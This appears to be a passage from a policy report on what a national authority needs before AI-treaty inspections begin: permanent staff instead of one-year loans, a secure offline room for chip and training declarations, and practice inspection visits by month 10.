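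Staffing would be harder to judge from outside, because an authority could fill all 12 posts and still be unprepared. If everyone on a treaty team hired in month 5 were on a one-year loan, like some that the Cabinet Office sought for J-AISI, the whole team would be due to leave in month 17, five months after the first possible inspection. Some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have blamed staff turnover and poor record-keeping for their trouble in reporting to the OPCW. Loans would help an authority start quickly, but at least the head of each escort team and the person in charge of the declarations should be permanent.

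The authority also needs **a secure room** before the first declarations arrive, with computers cut off from the internet and a record of everyone who opens a file. The declarations would show where a country's most valuable chips are and what its developers are training, so companies would have a good reason to delay if asked to send them to an ordinary government email address. Fitting out the room is cheap compared with hiring engineers, but vetting the people who will use it can take months. An authority without a secure room on day 120 would probably miss the deadline on day 180.

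The last sign is a calendar with **no rehearsal** by month 10. A willing operator can host a practice visit at any time, even before the law is complete. Rehearsals would uncover ordinary problems that statutes don't cover. For example, the operator may not have a key to the tenant's cage, or the only engineer who understands the logs may be on holiday. It would be better to discover this with colleagues playing the inspectors than during a real inspection, when a foreign team has a right to be there and will report what it finds.
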